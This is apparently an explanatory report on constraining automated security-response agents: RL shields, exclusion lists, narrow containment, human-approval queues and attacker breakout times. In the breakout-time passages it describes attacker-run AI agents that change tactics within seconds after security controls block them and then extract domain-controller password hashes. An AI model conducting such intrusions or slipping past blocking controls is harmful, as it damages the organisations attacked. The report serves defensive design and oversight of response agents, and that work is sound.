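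Dutta and colleagues report that the trained agent removed the attacker in at least 99% of cases. They also compared agents with and without the pre-execution check, which raised the reward in every case, by 17% to 70%.

That comparison measured the effect of the whole check on total reward, so it didn't separate the benefit of blocking an action from the benefit of the accompanying penalty. The reward also combined deductions for reimaging healthy devices, deductions for all reimaging, and the outcome of the attack, so the improvement could have come from less disruption or better defence. Dutta and colleagues didn't report how many healthy devices the agent reimaged, and they didn't test the effect of the later check.

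### When the agent can't see the attacker

Hsain and Almuhammadi's shield requires the true status of every host, including compromises that a real response agent may not have detected. Suppose that, in the sample attack, the agent has wrongly classified the gateway as clean. Waiting would then look safe because the attacker would seem to be gone. But the attacker could still destroy the gateway, which would break the rule.

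Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, address this with a shield that tracks every state consistent with the agent's observations and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. If the gateway might be compromised, the agent has to bring back a fourth host before it can wait. The engineer needs to know which changes are possible, but not their probabilities.

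Requiring an action to be safe in every possible state protects against hidden compromises, but it gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one. If almost any machine could be compromised, there may be no action that is safe in every state, and then the shield can't guarantee safety. Better detection would help by ruling out some of those states.

Carr and colleagues found that agents given the list of possible states but no shield still made unsafe choices.

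The list can also become very long. If each of 20 machines might be secretly compromised, there are more than a million combinations. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits the list by using several smaller shields. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also divides large problems into parts when it computes the winning states.

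### A wrong map or a stronger attacker

Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against forbidden states still works if its model includes changes that can't happen. The guarantee can fail if the model omits a change that can happen. An engineer who isn't sure whether a network link exists should therefore include it in the model, although the shield may then block actions unnecessarily.

If the engineer forgot to include the VPN link in the model, the program would find 23,858 winning states instead of 23,730. The attacker could force a violation in the real network from any of the extra 128 states, but the shield would classify them as safe and let the agent enter them.

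Another weakness of Alshiekh and colleagues' shield is that it stops restricting the agent if an observation contradicts its model, because their method then counts the game as won. This makes sense mathematically, since the guarantee covers only systems that match the model. In a company, it would be safer to suspend automatic containment and alert a person.

The model can also be wrong about timing or about whether an action works. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's model, the attacker and agent take turns, and every action has its expected effect. In a real attack, the intruder might compromise two machines while the agent is still isolating one, or the isolation command might fail.

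Another assumption is that the attacker can make at most two attempts at destruction. Suppose the attacker has destroyed the web server and workstation and still controls the gateway. The database and backup are clean, so three hosts are active. Under the limit, the agent can safely wait because the attacker has used both attempts. But if the attacker can destroy a third host, it can take down the gateway and break the rule immediately.

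The original network remained defensible when Hsain and Almuhammadi removed the limit and recalculated the shield. But the share of permitted actions fell from 71.8% to 46.3%, because the agent had to guard against more possible losses. The share of clean hosts fell much less, from 53.9% to 47.5%, partly because the attacker can destroy only hosts it already controls, so destruction never directly reduces the number of clean hosts.

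### Too many states to check

A network of five hosts is small enough to check completely in seconds. With the same statuses and records, ten hosts would have about 469 million states and 20 hosts about 4.6 quadrillion. An engineer could reduce the number of states by counting offline laptops instead of tracking each one, but the model would then leave out any important differences between laptops.

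A shield can also check only what could happen soon. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. While a snake moved towards the next crossing, their program calculated the risk of each turn it could take there. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took about three seconds in the worst case, and the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. An earlier shield for a similar problem took about six hours to compute in advance, though it looked only ten steps ahead.

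This approach misses any danger beyond the last step it checks. It also has no maximum calculation time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can wait for an answer. Waiting may be acceptable while an agent investigates a suspicious login, but it could be harmful while ransomware spreads.

They also found that the shield should stay on after training. The table shows how many of 1,000 games an agent won in a setting that encouraged it to take risks.

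| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield plus a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

The agent trained with a shield did worst when it played without one, probably for the same reason that the µRTS agents chose invalid units once their masks were removed. Penalising it for blocked actions helped, but it still won fewer games than the agent trained without a shield. But when Carr and colleagues gradually removed the shield, their agents continued to behave safely. Because the results are mixed, a company has good reason to keep the shield on.

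### Allowing a small risk

An ordinary shield blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state, however small the probability, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Nearly every action in a real network has some chance of contributing to an outage, so a shield that forbids outages may block almost everything.

A common alternative is to permit actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this rule as a fallback when no action meets its normal safety limit, so the agent always has at least one permitted action.

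Small risks add up. Suppose a shield permits any action with no more than a 1% chance of causing an outage. If an agent takes 50 actions at that limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Heck and colleagues show that shields that judge each step separately don't guarantee a limit on the total risk.

They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit while permitting every policy that meets it. Suppose half of all attacks start in the office and half in the warehouse, and a certain response always causes an outage. The company accepts a 50% chance of an outage per attack, so a policy that uses the response in only one of the two places meets the limit. But if the shield permits the response in both places, an agent could use it every time and always cause an outage. The shield therefore has to forbid the response in at least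 one place, which also blocks the acceptable policy of using it only there.

Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that take the agent's earlier choices into account. One version starts with strict limits and adds recorded sequences of actions when they fit within the total risk. It keeps the guarantee and blocks fewer actions than a strict shield, but it may need very many records. Such a shield enforces its limit on any agent, unlike a budget for average disruption, which works through training. Because the limit is a probability, an outage can happen even when the shield works correctly.

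The calculation also depends on knowing the probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that knowing how the system behaves in safety-relevant situations is a strong assumption, though most shielding methods make it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates a range for each probability from samples and plans for the worst values in that range. The resulting guarantee holds with high confidence, and the shield can permit more actions as samples accumulate.

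A company could estimate how often an isolation command fails by testing it repeatedly. It will have far fewer examples of real attacks, and attackers can change their methods after the company has collected those examples. It therefore makes sense to estimate the failure rates of the company's own tools but assume the worst about the attacker.

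## Which attacks go unanswered when actions are forbidden?

A company may put only a few machines off limits to its response agent, but attackers tend to want those machines most, so the rule can leave a large share of serious attacks unanswered. Allowing narrower actions on these machines, such as blocking one port instead of isolating the whole machine, can let the agent respond to some of those attacks.

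### Calculating coverage

To calculate coverage, an engineer groups past or simulated attacks by the actions that would have stopped them:

coverage = sum over all groups of (share of attacks in the group × c),

where c is 1 if the rules permit at least one effective action while there is still time, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and forbids automated action on 50 of them, including its domain controllers and production databases. If 30% of serious attacks can be stopped only by acting on one of those 50, the agent can stop at most 70% of serious attacks, even though it can act on 95% of the machines. On average, a restricted machine is involved in about eight times as many serious attacks as an ordinary one.

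The loss is larger when measured by damage. If an attack through a protected machine does five times as much damage as any other, the attacks the agent can stop account for 70/(70 + 150), or 32%, of the total damage.

Coverage also depends on which actions the rule forbids. This invented breakdown of 100 attacks pairs each one with the least disruptive action that would stop it.

| Action needed | Attacks | No action on protected machines | Account containment allowed | Port blocks also allowed |
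|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an ordinary machine | 70 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Contain an account on a protected machine | 12 | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Block one port on a protected machine | 10 | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Isolate a protected machine | 8 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Coverage | | 70% | 82% | 92% |

An attack on a domain controller often starts on another machine. An agent that isolates that machine quickly enough doesn't need to act on the domain controller, so a slower agent could leave more attacks unanswered under the same rules.

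### What Microsoft Defender contains without approval

Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from devices, accounts and email to identify what the attacker controls, then contains it without waiting for a person. Microsoft says the feature uses several kinds of machine learning model, including neural networks and small language models.

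| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other machines running Defender refuse traffic to and from it |
| Isolate a device (preview) | The device loses most network access for a limited time |
| Contain a user | Machines running Defender block the account's network logins and remote sessions |
| Disable a user | The account stops working |
| Contain an IP address (preview) | Machines running Defender refuse traffic to and from an address linked to an unmanaged device |

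Microsoft claims that its containment actions are at least 99% precise, which would mean at most one mistake in 100. In *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025), it claimed more than 99.99% confidence, which would mean fewer than one in 10,000. Both figures are Microsoft's own, and an average across all containments doesn't show how often Defender is wrong about servers.

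Microsoft claims that Defender disrupts ransomware attacks in an average of three minutes. It reports that Defender isolated a device at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds after the first detection. The decision took 102 seconds and the isolation took 26. This automatic isolation currently works only on workstations, so it doesn't put servers at risk of the same kind of outage.

On domain controllers, DHCP servers and DNS servers, which it treats as critical assets, Defender blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic, according to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*. Sharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, says the aim is to stop the attacker from spreading while keeping the server's essential functions running.

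An alert on a critical asset may also need less supporting evidence to be convincing. Fenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, argues that these machines have less routine activity, so an alert is more likely to mean a real attack. Suppose that on laptops an alert has a harmless cause 99 times for every real attack, but on domain controllers only four times. The probability that the alert means an attack is then 1% on a laptop and 20% on a domain controller. 20% is still far below the 95% that might justify isolating an important server, but it could justify a much milder action.

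### What happens when a company excludes a machine

Administrators can exclude user accounts, device groups and IP addresses from Defender's automatic containment. Microsoft advises against this in *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* because it can make the protection less effective. Excluding a device group also affects automated investigation, so a company that only wants to prevent outages could lose some of its ability to find attacks.

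The "Semi - require approval for all folders" level requires approval for all remediation actions that follow an automated investigation. According to Microsoft, attack disruption can still act without approval at the "Semi" levels. To exclude a device group from containment, an administrator has to choose "No automated response".

A company that pays Microsoft's experts to respond on its behalf can give them an exclusion list too. Microsoft says that if an attack affects a listed machine or user, the experts offer guidance but take no action. The company then needs someone available who can follow it.

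Trend Micro, another security vendor, gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends excluding critical devices from certain response actions because those actions could obstruct important services. Administrators can set a separate exclusion list of up to 2,000 machines for each action. The furniture wholesaler could therefore exclude the database from isolation while still allowing a less disruptive response.

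The two companies' advice is easier to reconcile if exclusions apply to individual actions. Excluding a domain controller only from full isolation prevents an obvious outage and still lets Defender block just the malicious traffic. Excluding it from every action removes that option and usually reduces coverage more.

Some exclusions restrict people as well as automated agents. Trend Micro's exclusions apply no matter where in its console someone triggers the action, and Trellix's *Excluding host sets from containment* says nobody can approve a containment request for an excluded host. Trellix gives the example of a mail server, since containing it could disrupt email across a company. If that server is spreading malware, an administrator may have to change the exclusion before anyone can contain it.

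Microsoft is previewing an allow-list of remote response actions for domain controllers and similar machines. The customer sets the list when installing Defender, and Microsoft says nobody can alter it after deployment. This protects the list from an attacker who steals an administrator's account. It also means the customer can't simply add a missing action during an attack.

### Why attackers end up on protected machines

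Many other machines depend on a domain controller, which makes it both valuable to an attacker and risky to isolate. The controller stores password data for every account in its domain and can send settings to machines across the company. An attacker who controls it can create administrator accounts, turn off antivirus software and distribute ransomware.

Microsoft reported in 2025 that attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks (those directed by a person). In more than 35% of cases, a domain controller was the main machine spreading the ransomware. A later Microsoft article gives the same 78% for high-value assets in general, so the figure for domain controllers alone is uncertain.

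These percentages make the 30% in the invented example look plausible, or even low. They don't directly measure the coverage lost by protecting domain controllers, because an agent may be able to stop the attacker earlier or contain a stolen account instead.

In one attack on a manufacturer, containment moved from accounts to the domain controller. The attacker, who was trying to deploy Akira ransomware, first used an ordinary user's account to steal passwords, and Defender contained that account. The attacker then obtained an administrator's account, logged into the domain controller and created two more administrator accounts.

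When the attacker tried to run the ransomware there, Defender contained the stolen administrator account, one of the new accounts and the device the attacker was using. The attacker then logged in with the other new account and began encrypting machines over the network. Defender responded by containing that account and part of the domain controller's traffic. Microsoft says this blocked the attempted encryption on every targeted machine that ran Defender. Because Defender did both at once, it's unclear whether containing the account alone would have been enough if the company had excluded the domain controller.

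A longer attack shows the limits of containing accounts one by one. In June 2025, an attacker entered a public-sector organisation through a web server and soon obtained the organisation's stored password data from a domain controller. Defender blocked accounts as the attacker used them, but the attacker kept switching to others. The attacker also gained access to at least 14 servers by trying passwords across many accounts.

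Microsoft then activated a feature called predictive shielding, which restricts accounts whose passwords an attacker has probably stolen, even if the attacker hasn't used them yet. The attacker turned to other servers in search of new passwords, and the campaign stopped on 28 July. Predictive shielding may have prevented much worse damage, but it also risks locking out employees whose passwords were never stolen. Microsoft doesn't report how many legitimate logins the feature blocked.

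Attackers can also use machines that the response agent can't control. A company may have old computers, cameras or printers without security software, and Microsoft notes that isolating such a device can require someone to find and physically disconnect it. In an older attack Microsoft describes, the intruder used an unmanaged device to try to encrypt files on other machines. Defender had already contained the stolen account, so machines running Defender refused the connection. Other unmanaged machines wouldn't have had this protection.

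Hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one physical server, create a similar problem. If an agent isolates a server running Microsoft's Hyper-V, it also cuts off every virtual machine on that server, which could interrupt 30 services if there are 30 machines. But if a company entirely forbids isolating these servers, an attacker who controls the hypervisor may be able to damage every virtual machine it runs.

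Coverage can fall further if attackers learn the rules. If half of the attackers who would have used ordinary machines in the earlier example switch to protected ones, where the agent can't act, coverage falls from 70% to 35% even though the exclusion list hasn't changed.

### Factories and hospitals

In a factory or hospital, an interrupted connection can put people in danger. An isolated controller might stop receiving commands from the operators, and an isolated patient monitor might stop sending alarms to the nurses' station. In these settings, NIST's advice to consider continuity before automatically disabling a system gives an operator good reason to forbid full isolation of equipment that has to stay connected, though it doesn't forbid every automated response.

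Lopes, Moura and Marinheiro (2026) warn in *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* that scanning small connected devices can overload them or disrupt their operation. An agent that normally checks a machine before containing it may therefore have to investigate alerts on these devices through passive monitoring, which means observing the traffic they already send. Passive monitoring is safer for the device but can miss a vulnerable service that isn't sending anything.

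Lopes and colleagues built a system that chooses among three levels of response to a vulnerability in a device. It copies the device's traffic to a monitoring system at the lowest level, blocks access to the vulnerable service at the next, and quarantines the whole device at the highest. The choice depends on how severe the vulnerability is, how likely attackers are to exploit it, and how important and exposed the device is.

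This system reduced the number of vulnerabilities requiring immediate action by about 75% without missing any that attackers were known to have exploited. It could also enforce a response within milliseconds. But the 75% figure is based on vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how many outages the system would prevent during a live attack.

For a device that must stay connected, an operator could allow the first two levels and forbid automatic quarantine. The agent could then monitor an infusion pump and block its unused remote-administration service without cutting the connection nurses rely on. The agent could also contain an office computer before an attacker used it to reach the pump.

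Another option is to permit only a device's normal communications. The security vendor Darktrace offers this as one of its automatic responses. This approach may suit factory controllers, which often exchange the same kinds of message with the same machines. However, an emergency shutdown command is also unusual, so engineers would need to make sure the response couldn't block it.

### Blocking part of a machine's traffic

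A narrow action tries to remove the attacker's access while disrupting as little legitimate work as possible. For example, Darktrace's product may respond to suspicious file sharing by blocking connections only on port 445, which Windows uses to share files. If the attacker is sending stolen files to one outside server, an agent could block only connections to that server. Hammar also lists controlling network traffic among the responses that can limit an attacker's movement.

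A domain controller receives login requests from other machines, while ransomware running on it connects outwards to encrypt files on those machines. If the other machines refuse file-sharing connections from the domain controller, they can block the encryption and still send login requests to the controller.

Containing an account can also be selective. Defender blocks a contained user's network logins, file-sharing connections and remote desktop sessions on protected machines, but it doesn't disable the account in the company's login system. The clerk at the furniture wholesaler might still read her email in a browser, but the invoice program will fail if it needs the same account to open files on a server.

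A narrower action also requires less certainty than the 95% needed to isolate the production server in the earlier example. If blocking one port reduces the harm of a mistake from 20 to 1 and still stops the attack, the break-even probability falls to 50%. If the block provides only half the benefit, the break-even probability is 67%. The agent can therefore act earlier, and can act on machines it would otherwise have to leave alone.

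The best published figure for attack progress comes from a ransomware attack on a large educational institution (Microsoft, 2026). The attacker tried to distribute ransomware through Group Policy, the Windows system that sends settings to machines across an organization. Defender protected 700 devices against malicious policies and blocked about 97% of the attempted encryption overall.

The 97% includes Defender's other protections, so it doesn't measure the effect of the policy block alone. But blocking new policies is clearly less disruptive than isolating devices. Isolating 700 devices could have cut off up to a third of the institution's more than 2,000. Blocking new policies would mainly delay changes to settings, which can usually wait.

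Fenigshtein reports that in 40% of the incidents that triggered Defender's treatment of critical assets, Defender disrupted the attack several days earlier. In another 40%, it acted on weak signals that it would previously have missed. He also describes a company where an attack encrypted domain controllers running another vendor's product but not those running Defender. These are the vendor's own results, and one favourable case isn't enough to compare the products in general. He doesn't report how much legitimate work the containment interrupted.

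Narrow actions can fail if the agent misunderstands the attack. Blocking file sharing won't stop an intruder who is using remote desktop, and blocking one outside address won't help if the malware can use another. A company can let the agent start with a narrow block and isolate the machine if the attack continues, but the attacker may do more damage before then.

Exceptions can weaken full isolation in the same way. Trend Micro lets administrators allow selected traffic to and from an isolated machine, and Microsoft offers a similar option. Microsoft warns that any exception increases risk, since an attacker may be able to use the remaining connection.

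Even a well-chosen narrow action won't stop every attack. In the earlier example, eight of the 100 attacks can be stopped only by fully isolating a protected machine. For those, the company has to permit the outage, accept the attack or leave the decision to a person.

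## What does human approval prevent, and how much time does it cost?

A person who reviews an agent's requests can stop it from isolating the wrong server, but only if they notice the mistake and answer in time. Attackers who spread to a second machine take about half an hour on average to do so. If approval takes ten minutes, a rough calculation suggests that about a quarter of them will spread while the agent waits. It is much less clear how many mistakes reviewers catch.

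### A published playbook

Under tiered approval, the agent asks a person about only some of its actions. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a template for AI agents and other security automation, sorts them like this:

| Action | Runs at once | Waits for a person | Off limits to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | Ordinary machines with strong evidence of compromise | Machines tagged as production or high-value | Machines on a do-not-isolate list, such as domain controllers |
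| Block an address or domain | Known malicious addresses and domains | Anything linked to a business-critical service | Addresses on an allow-list or belonging to critical partners |
| Disable an account | Ordinary users with several high-confidence alerts | Administrators, and executives on a protected list | Listed service accounts, unless specific override criteria apply |

To isolate an ordinary machine, the agent needs a high-confidence alert, such as confirmed ransomware, and more than ten malicious verdicts on the file from Google's threat intelligence service. The playbook also mentions evidence about any domain or address the machine has contacted, but joins it to the other conditions with "AND/OR". Before software could enforce the rule, an engineer would have to decide whether the agent needs that evidence.

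After isolating a machine, the agent checks its status and tries to connect to it from a test machine. If the isolation failed, it refers the case to an analyst. For a production machine, the agent must create a high-priority task and wait for an analyst's approval. Disabling a listed executive's account requires a senior analyst or a manager.

At the furniture wholesaler, the agent could isolate the clerk's laptop and block the attacker's domain without asking. It would leave her account alone if someone had listed it as a critical service account because it sends the invoices. Otherwise, the agent would disable it without giving a reviewer the chance to object. Tiered approval therefore depends on an accurate list of assets just as much as a mask does.

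Under the playbook, the agent records the machine's name, its address and the reason for isolating it. A reviewer could use these details to look up the alert, but they don't show what will stop working if the machine goes offline. A more useful approval request would list the services that depend on the machine, any evidence that the machine is healthy, and a narrower action if one exists.

### Approval levels in Microsoft Defender

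Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes five settings for the clean-up that follows an automated investigation. In two of them, the suspicious file's location determines which actions need approval.

| Level | Runs at once | Waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Action against anything judged malicious | – |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Action on files in temporary folders | Action on files anywhere else |
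| Semi, core folders | Action on files outside system folders | Action on files in system folders, such as Windows |
| Semi, all folders | – | Action on any file |
| No automated response | – | – (no automated investigation runs) |

The core-folder setting addresses the kind of mistake McAfee made in 2010, when its software quarantined a file that Windows needs to run. A person reviewing the quarantine might have recognised the file's name. But Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* explains that Defender's ordinary antivirus feature can also quarantine files, so the setting doesn't cover every case.

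Whether Defender needs approval also depends on the strength of the evidence. At the level that exempts temporary folders, it waits for approval if it considers an item only suspicious, according to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*.

Defender originally required approval for every clean-up action by default. Microsoft later made full automation the default, first for new customers and then, in February 2021, for existing customers who had opted into preview features. Announcing the second change in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, israelcohen (2021) wrote that long waits for approval had left companies at high risk, that detection had become more accurate, and that administrators could now undo an action.

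Microsoft found that companies using full automation removed 40% more high-confidence malware samples than companies using lower levels of automation. Approval delays may not account for the whole difference, because companies that choose full automation may differ in other ways, and the lower levels may include companies with no automated response at all. The figure also doesn't measure how many harmless files Defender quarantined.

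### When nobody answers

An approval gate needs a rule for unanswered requests. It can refuse the action by default or carry it out by default.

If nobody approves a pending clean-up action within seven days, Defender treats it as rejected. The playbook has no deadline, so a production machine would stay connected until someone responded. This difference doesn't matter in an attack that spreads within an hour, because an unapproved action would still be pending under either rule.

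Sophos, which responds to attacks on behalf of other companies, lets customers choose whether its staff can act without approval. In "Collaborate" mode, the customer directs the response but can opt to let Sophos's staff contain the attack if they have phoned every listed contact and received no acknowledgement. In "Authorize" mode, the staff contain attacks without waiting and inform the customer afterwards. Both modes are safer than letting an unanswered request trigger an agent automatically, because a person at Sophos still handles the response.

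The better default depends on the target. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a machine is compromised, and nobody has answered its request. The silence isn't evidence, so the agent should still be 80% sure. If wrongly isolating a laptop does as much harm as correctly isolating it does good, the expected reward from acting is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. If wrongly isolating a production server does 20 times as much harm, the expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2. The company should let the agent isolate the laptop by default but not the server, unless an attack left alone would do enough further damage to change the result.

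Attackers can exploit either default for unanswered requests. If the gate refuses them, an attacker can strike at night or create enough alerts to keep the reviewers busy. If the gate approves them, an attacker can plant false evidence at night so that the agent takes down a healthy machine. Calling several people, as Sophos does, makes these attacks harder.

### How quickly attackers move

Breakout time is the time between an attacker's first access and their move to a second machine. Two security vendors published averages for 2025: CrowdStrike (2026), whose figures cover criminal attacks, and ReliaQuest, in *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026).

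| Vendor | Average breakout in 2024 | Average breakout in 2025 | Fastest breakout in 2025 | Fastest data theft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 27 seconds | Began within 4 minutes |
| ReliaQuest | 48 minutes | 34 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |

These averages appear to be means, so a few slow intrusions could raise them considerably. They presumably also exclude attackers who never reached a second machine, including any that defenders stopped first.

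Intrusions run by AI agents may be faster still. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack that CrowdStrike investigated at an Argentine healthcare organisation. When security controls blocked the attacker's AI agent, it switched tactics within 29 seconds and targeted the domain controller. Seventeen minutes later, it had extracted five password hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse.

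In July 2026, Amazon recorded an AI agent completing an attack on one of its decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. An attack on a decoy may be unusually quick, because decoys are designed to let attackers in. In May 2026, Sysdig, a security vendor, observed an intrusion in which a language-model agent took over after the initial break-in. The whole attack took less than an hour, and the agent copied an internal database in under two minutes.

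An attacker using an AI agent can also do more during a review. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers estimates that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a human attacker. At that rate, an agent could issue about 250 commands during a ten-minute review.

CrowdStrike's executives now want to abandon breakout time as a measure, and its president, Michael Sentonas, argued that there was "no gap left to measure". That seems too strong for attacks in general, since CrowdStrike's own average breakout time for 2025 was 29 minutes. But the company reports that its threat hunters had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Microsoft also warned that AI had cut steps such as moving between machines from days to minutes.

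Another widely quoted figure, 22 seconds, is the median time in 2025 between one group breaking in and a second group receiving access, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*. The time is so short partly because the first group often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

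ReliaQuest, which sells automation, reports that containment takes four minutes with automation and 16 hours by hand, although it describes the 16 hours as an average in one place and a maximum in another. These figures cover the whole of containment, so approval accounts for only part of the difference.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, published a more detailed breakdown of its response time after AI agents attacked its ticketing system in September 2026. It detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin responding, and needed another nine hours to contain it. Faster detection would have saved at most 19 minutes out of more than a day. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with analysts on duty should respond much faster.

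### The chance that an attack spreads first

Whether an attack spreads before approval depends on how much both the breakout time and the review time vary. A simple model assumes that both follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones are rare. If the average breakout time is b, the probability that the attacker is still on the first machine after t minutes is e^(−t/b). Averaging this over review times with a mean of r gives b/(b + r). The chance that the attack spreads first is therefore

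r / (r + b).

With CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes for b, this gives:

| Average time to approval | Chance that the attack spreads first |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6% |
| 10 minutes | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 51% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 16 hours | 97% |

This table measures time from the attacker's first access, but the agent can't request approval until it has detected something. If detection takes five minutes, 16% of attackers will have spread before the agent makes its request. If review then takes ten minutes on average, 37% will have spread by the time the agent gets approval. Waiting for approval accounts for about 22 percentage points of that, and only faster detection could prevent the rest.

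The result also depends heavily on how attackers' times are distributed, which neither vendor published. If half of attackers averaged 5 minutes and the other half averaged 53, the overall average would still be 29 minutes, but 41% of attacks would spread before a ten-minute review finished, instead of 26%. If AI agents cut the average to ten minutes for all attackers, the figure would be 50%.

For protected assets, the time an attacker needs to do serious damage may be a better deadline than breakout time, because an attacker who has reached a domain controller has usually already moved there from another machine. In the Argentine case, the AI agent took 17 minutes to get the password hashes. Under the same model, a reviewer who averages ten minutes per request would take longer than 17 minutes on about 18% of requests.

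A late approval still has some value, since isolating a machine after the attacker has reached a second one can keep the attacker from reaching a third. The company can also let the agent apply a narrower block while it waits for approval.

### What happens when requests form a queue

During a large incident, a request may have to wait while the reviewer deals with earlier ones. Suppose one analyst spends an average of five minutes on each request and can therefore handle 12 an hour. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, and review times are exponential, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time to a decision as

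60 / (12 − λ) minutes.

This includes the wait and the review. The time to a decision is also exponentially distributed in this model, so the earlier formula gives the chance that an attack spreads before the decision.

| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision | Chance that the attack spreads first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 minutes | 19% |
| 6 | 10 minutes | 26% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 51% |
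| 11 | 60 minutes | 67% |
| 12 or more | Keeps growing | Approaches 100% |

The average time to a decision doubles when requests rise from ten an hour to eleven. A company that tests its approval process on a quiet day could therefore badly underestimate the delay during an attack.

Approval often takes longer in real attacks because requests arrive together. If ransomware starts on 40 machines at once and the agent requests approval for each, one analyst spending five minutes per request would make the last decision after 200 minutes. Four analysts could finish in 50 minutes, which may still be too slow.

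Defender lets an analyst select several pending actions of the same type and approve them together, according to Microsoft's *The Action center*. This could turn 40 decisions about isolating machines into one. But if the agent were as inaccurate as the models in OpenSec, about 12 of the 40 machines would be healthy, and the analyst would isolate those too. The agent could reduce this risk by grouping only machines with the same evidence and similar roles.

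The order in which an analyst reviews requests also matters. An analyst who takes them in order of arrival might spend half an hour on requests about six laptops while an attacker copies the customer database. Putting the most urgent request first would avoid this, but the agent would have to judge urgency correctly.

### Darktrace's ransomware case

*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) describes an attack on a Darktrace customer in which the security team never approved containment. Heinemeyer worked for Darktrace, whose product was running in "Human Confirmation Mode", in which it recommends actions but carries them out only after the security team approves them.

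The attack began when a device downloaded a program from a server that no other device on the network had contacted. Darktrace's product recommended blocking connections to that server's address on one port. The device then contacted the server again, and the product recommended blocking all of the device's outgoing traffic. The device later made more than 160,000 failed connections to other machines, which looked like a search for targets.

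After four quiet days, the device contacted another unusual domain. A day later, it tried to spread a remote administration tool to 38 devices and compromised 28 of them with a malicious file. At 08:03 the product recommended restricting the first device to its normal behaviour, and at 08:43 it recommended blocking all of its outgoing connections. Other devices then began encrypting files, and Darktrace eventually saw this activity from 40 machines.

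Heinemeyer claims that the product would have stopped the attack at the first download if it had been allowed to act. That is plausible, but it's a vendor's account of one incident that the vendor chose to publish. He doesn't explain why the security team failed to respond, or say how many healthy devices the product would have disrupted if it had acted on every recommendation.

The case is stronger evidence against leaving requests unanswered than against requiring approval. The attacker was quiet for four days, so even a reviewer who took several hours could have contained the first device before the malware spread. The first recommended action, blocking one address on one port, would also have done little harm if Darktrace had been wrong, so there was little reason to make it wait. A rule to apply the block automatically after an hour without an answer would probably have been enough.

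### Do reviewers catch false containment?

A reviewer may know things that the agent doesn't. AT&T's security analysts describe how SentinelOne, an automated security product, stopped a program on a customer's server one evening because the program seemed to be evading detection. It was business automation software that had run on that server for months, and the customer complained the next morning that it should never be stopped.

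AT&T argues that a person could have considered the program's history and the effect on the business before acting. That seems right in this case, since several months of normal operation is good evidence that a program is harmless. But AT&T was selling the services of human analysts. Its analysts received the alarm in the evening, but apparently the customer recognised the mistake the next day. If the analysts had received an approval request instead, they might have approved it.

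To measure what review achieves, a company needs to count both the false and the correct containments that the reviewer rejects. In the earlier example, an agent proposes 60 containments in a month, 12 of them against healthy machines. If the reviewer rejects nine of the 12 false containments and four of the 48 correct ones, the agent carries out 47, of which three are false. The false containment rate falls from 20% to about 6%, but four real attacks are not contained.

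Companies are more likely to know the approval rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer approves 97 of 100 requests. If 30 are wrong, which is roughly the error rate of the models in OpenSec, the reviewer has approved at least 27 mistakes and may be careless. If only one is wrong, as Microsoft claims for Defender's containment actions, the reviewer has rejected at least two correct requests and may be too cautious.

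A quick decision is also hard to interpret. An analyst may need only ten seconds to recognise familiar malware on a laptop, but a ten-second approval to isolate a production database is more worrying, particularly if the analyst never opened the logs.

A better test is to mix in requests that the company knows are wrong, with the final step disconnected so that an approval does nothing. If a reviewer approves nine out of ten of these, the review provides little protection. The test requests have to resemble real ones, because an obvious mistake would make the reviewer look more careful than they are. The company should also include some requests that correctly respond to real attacks, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

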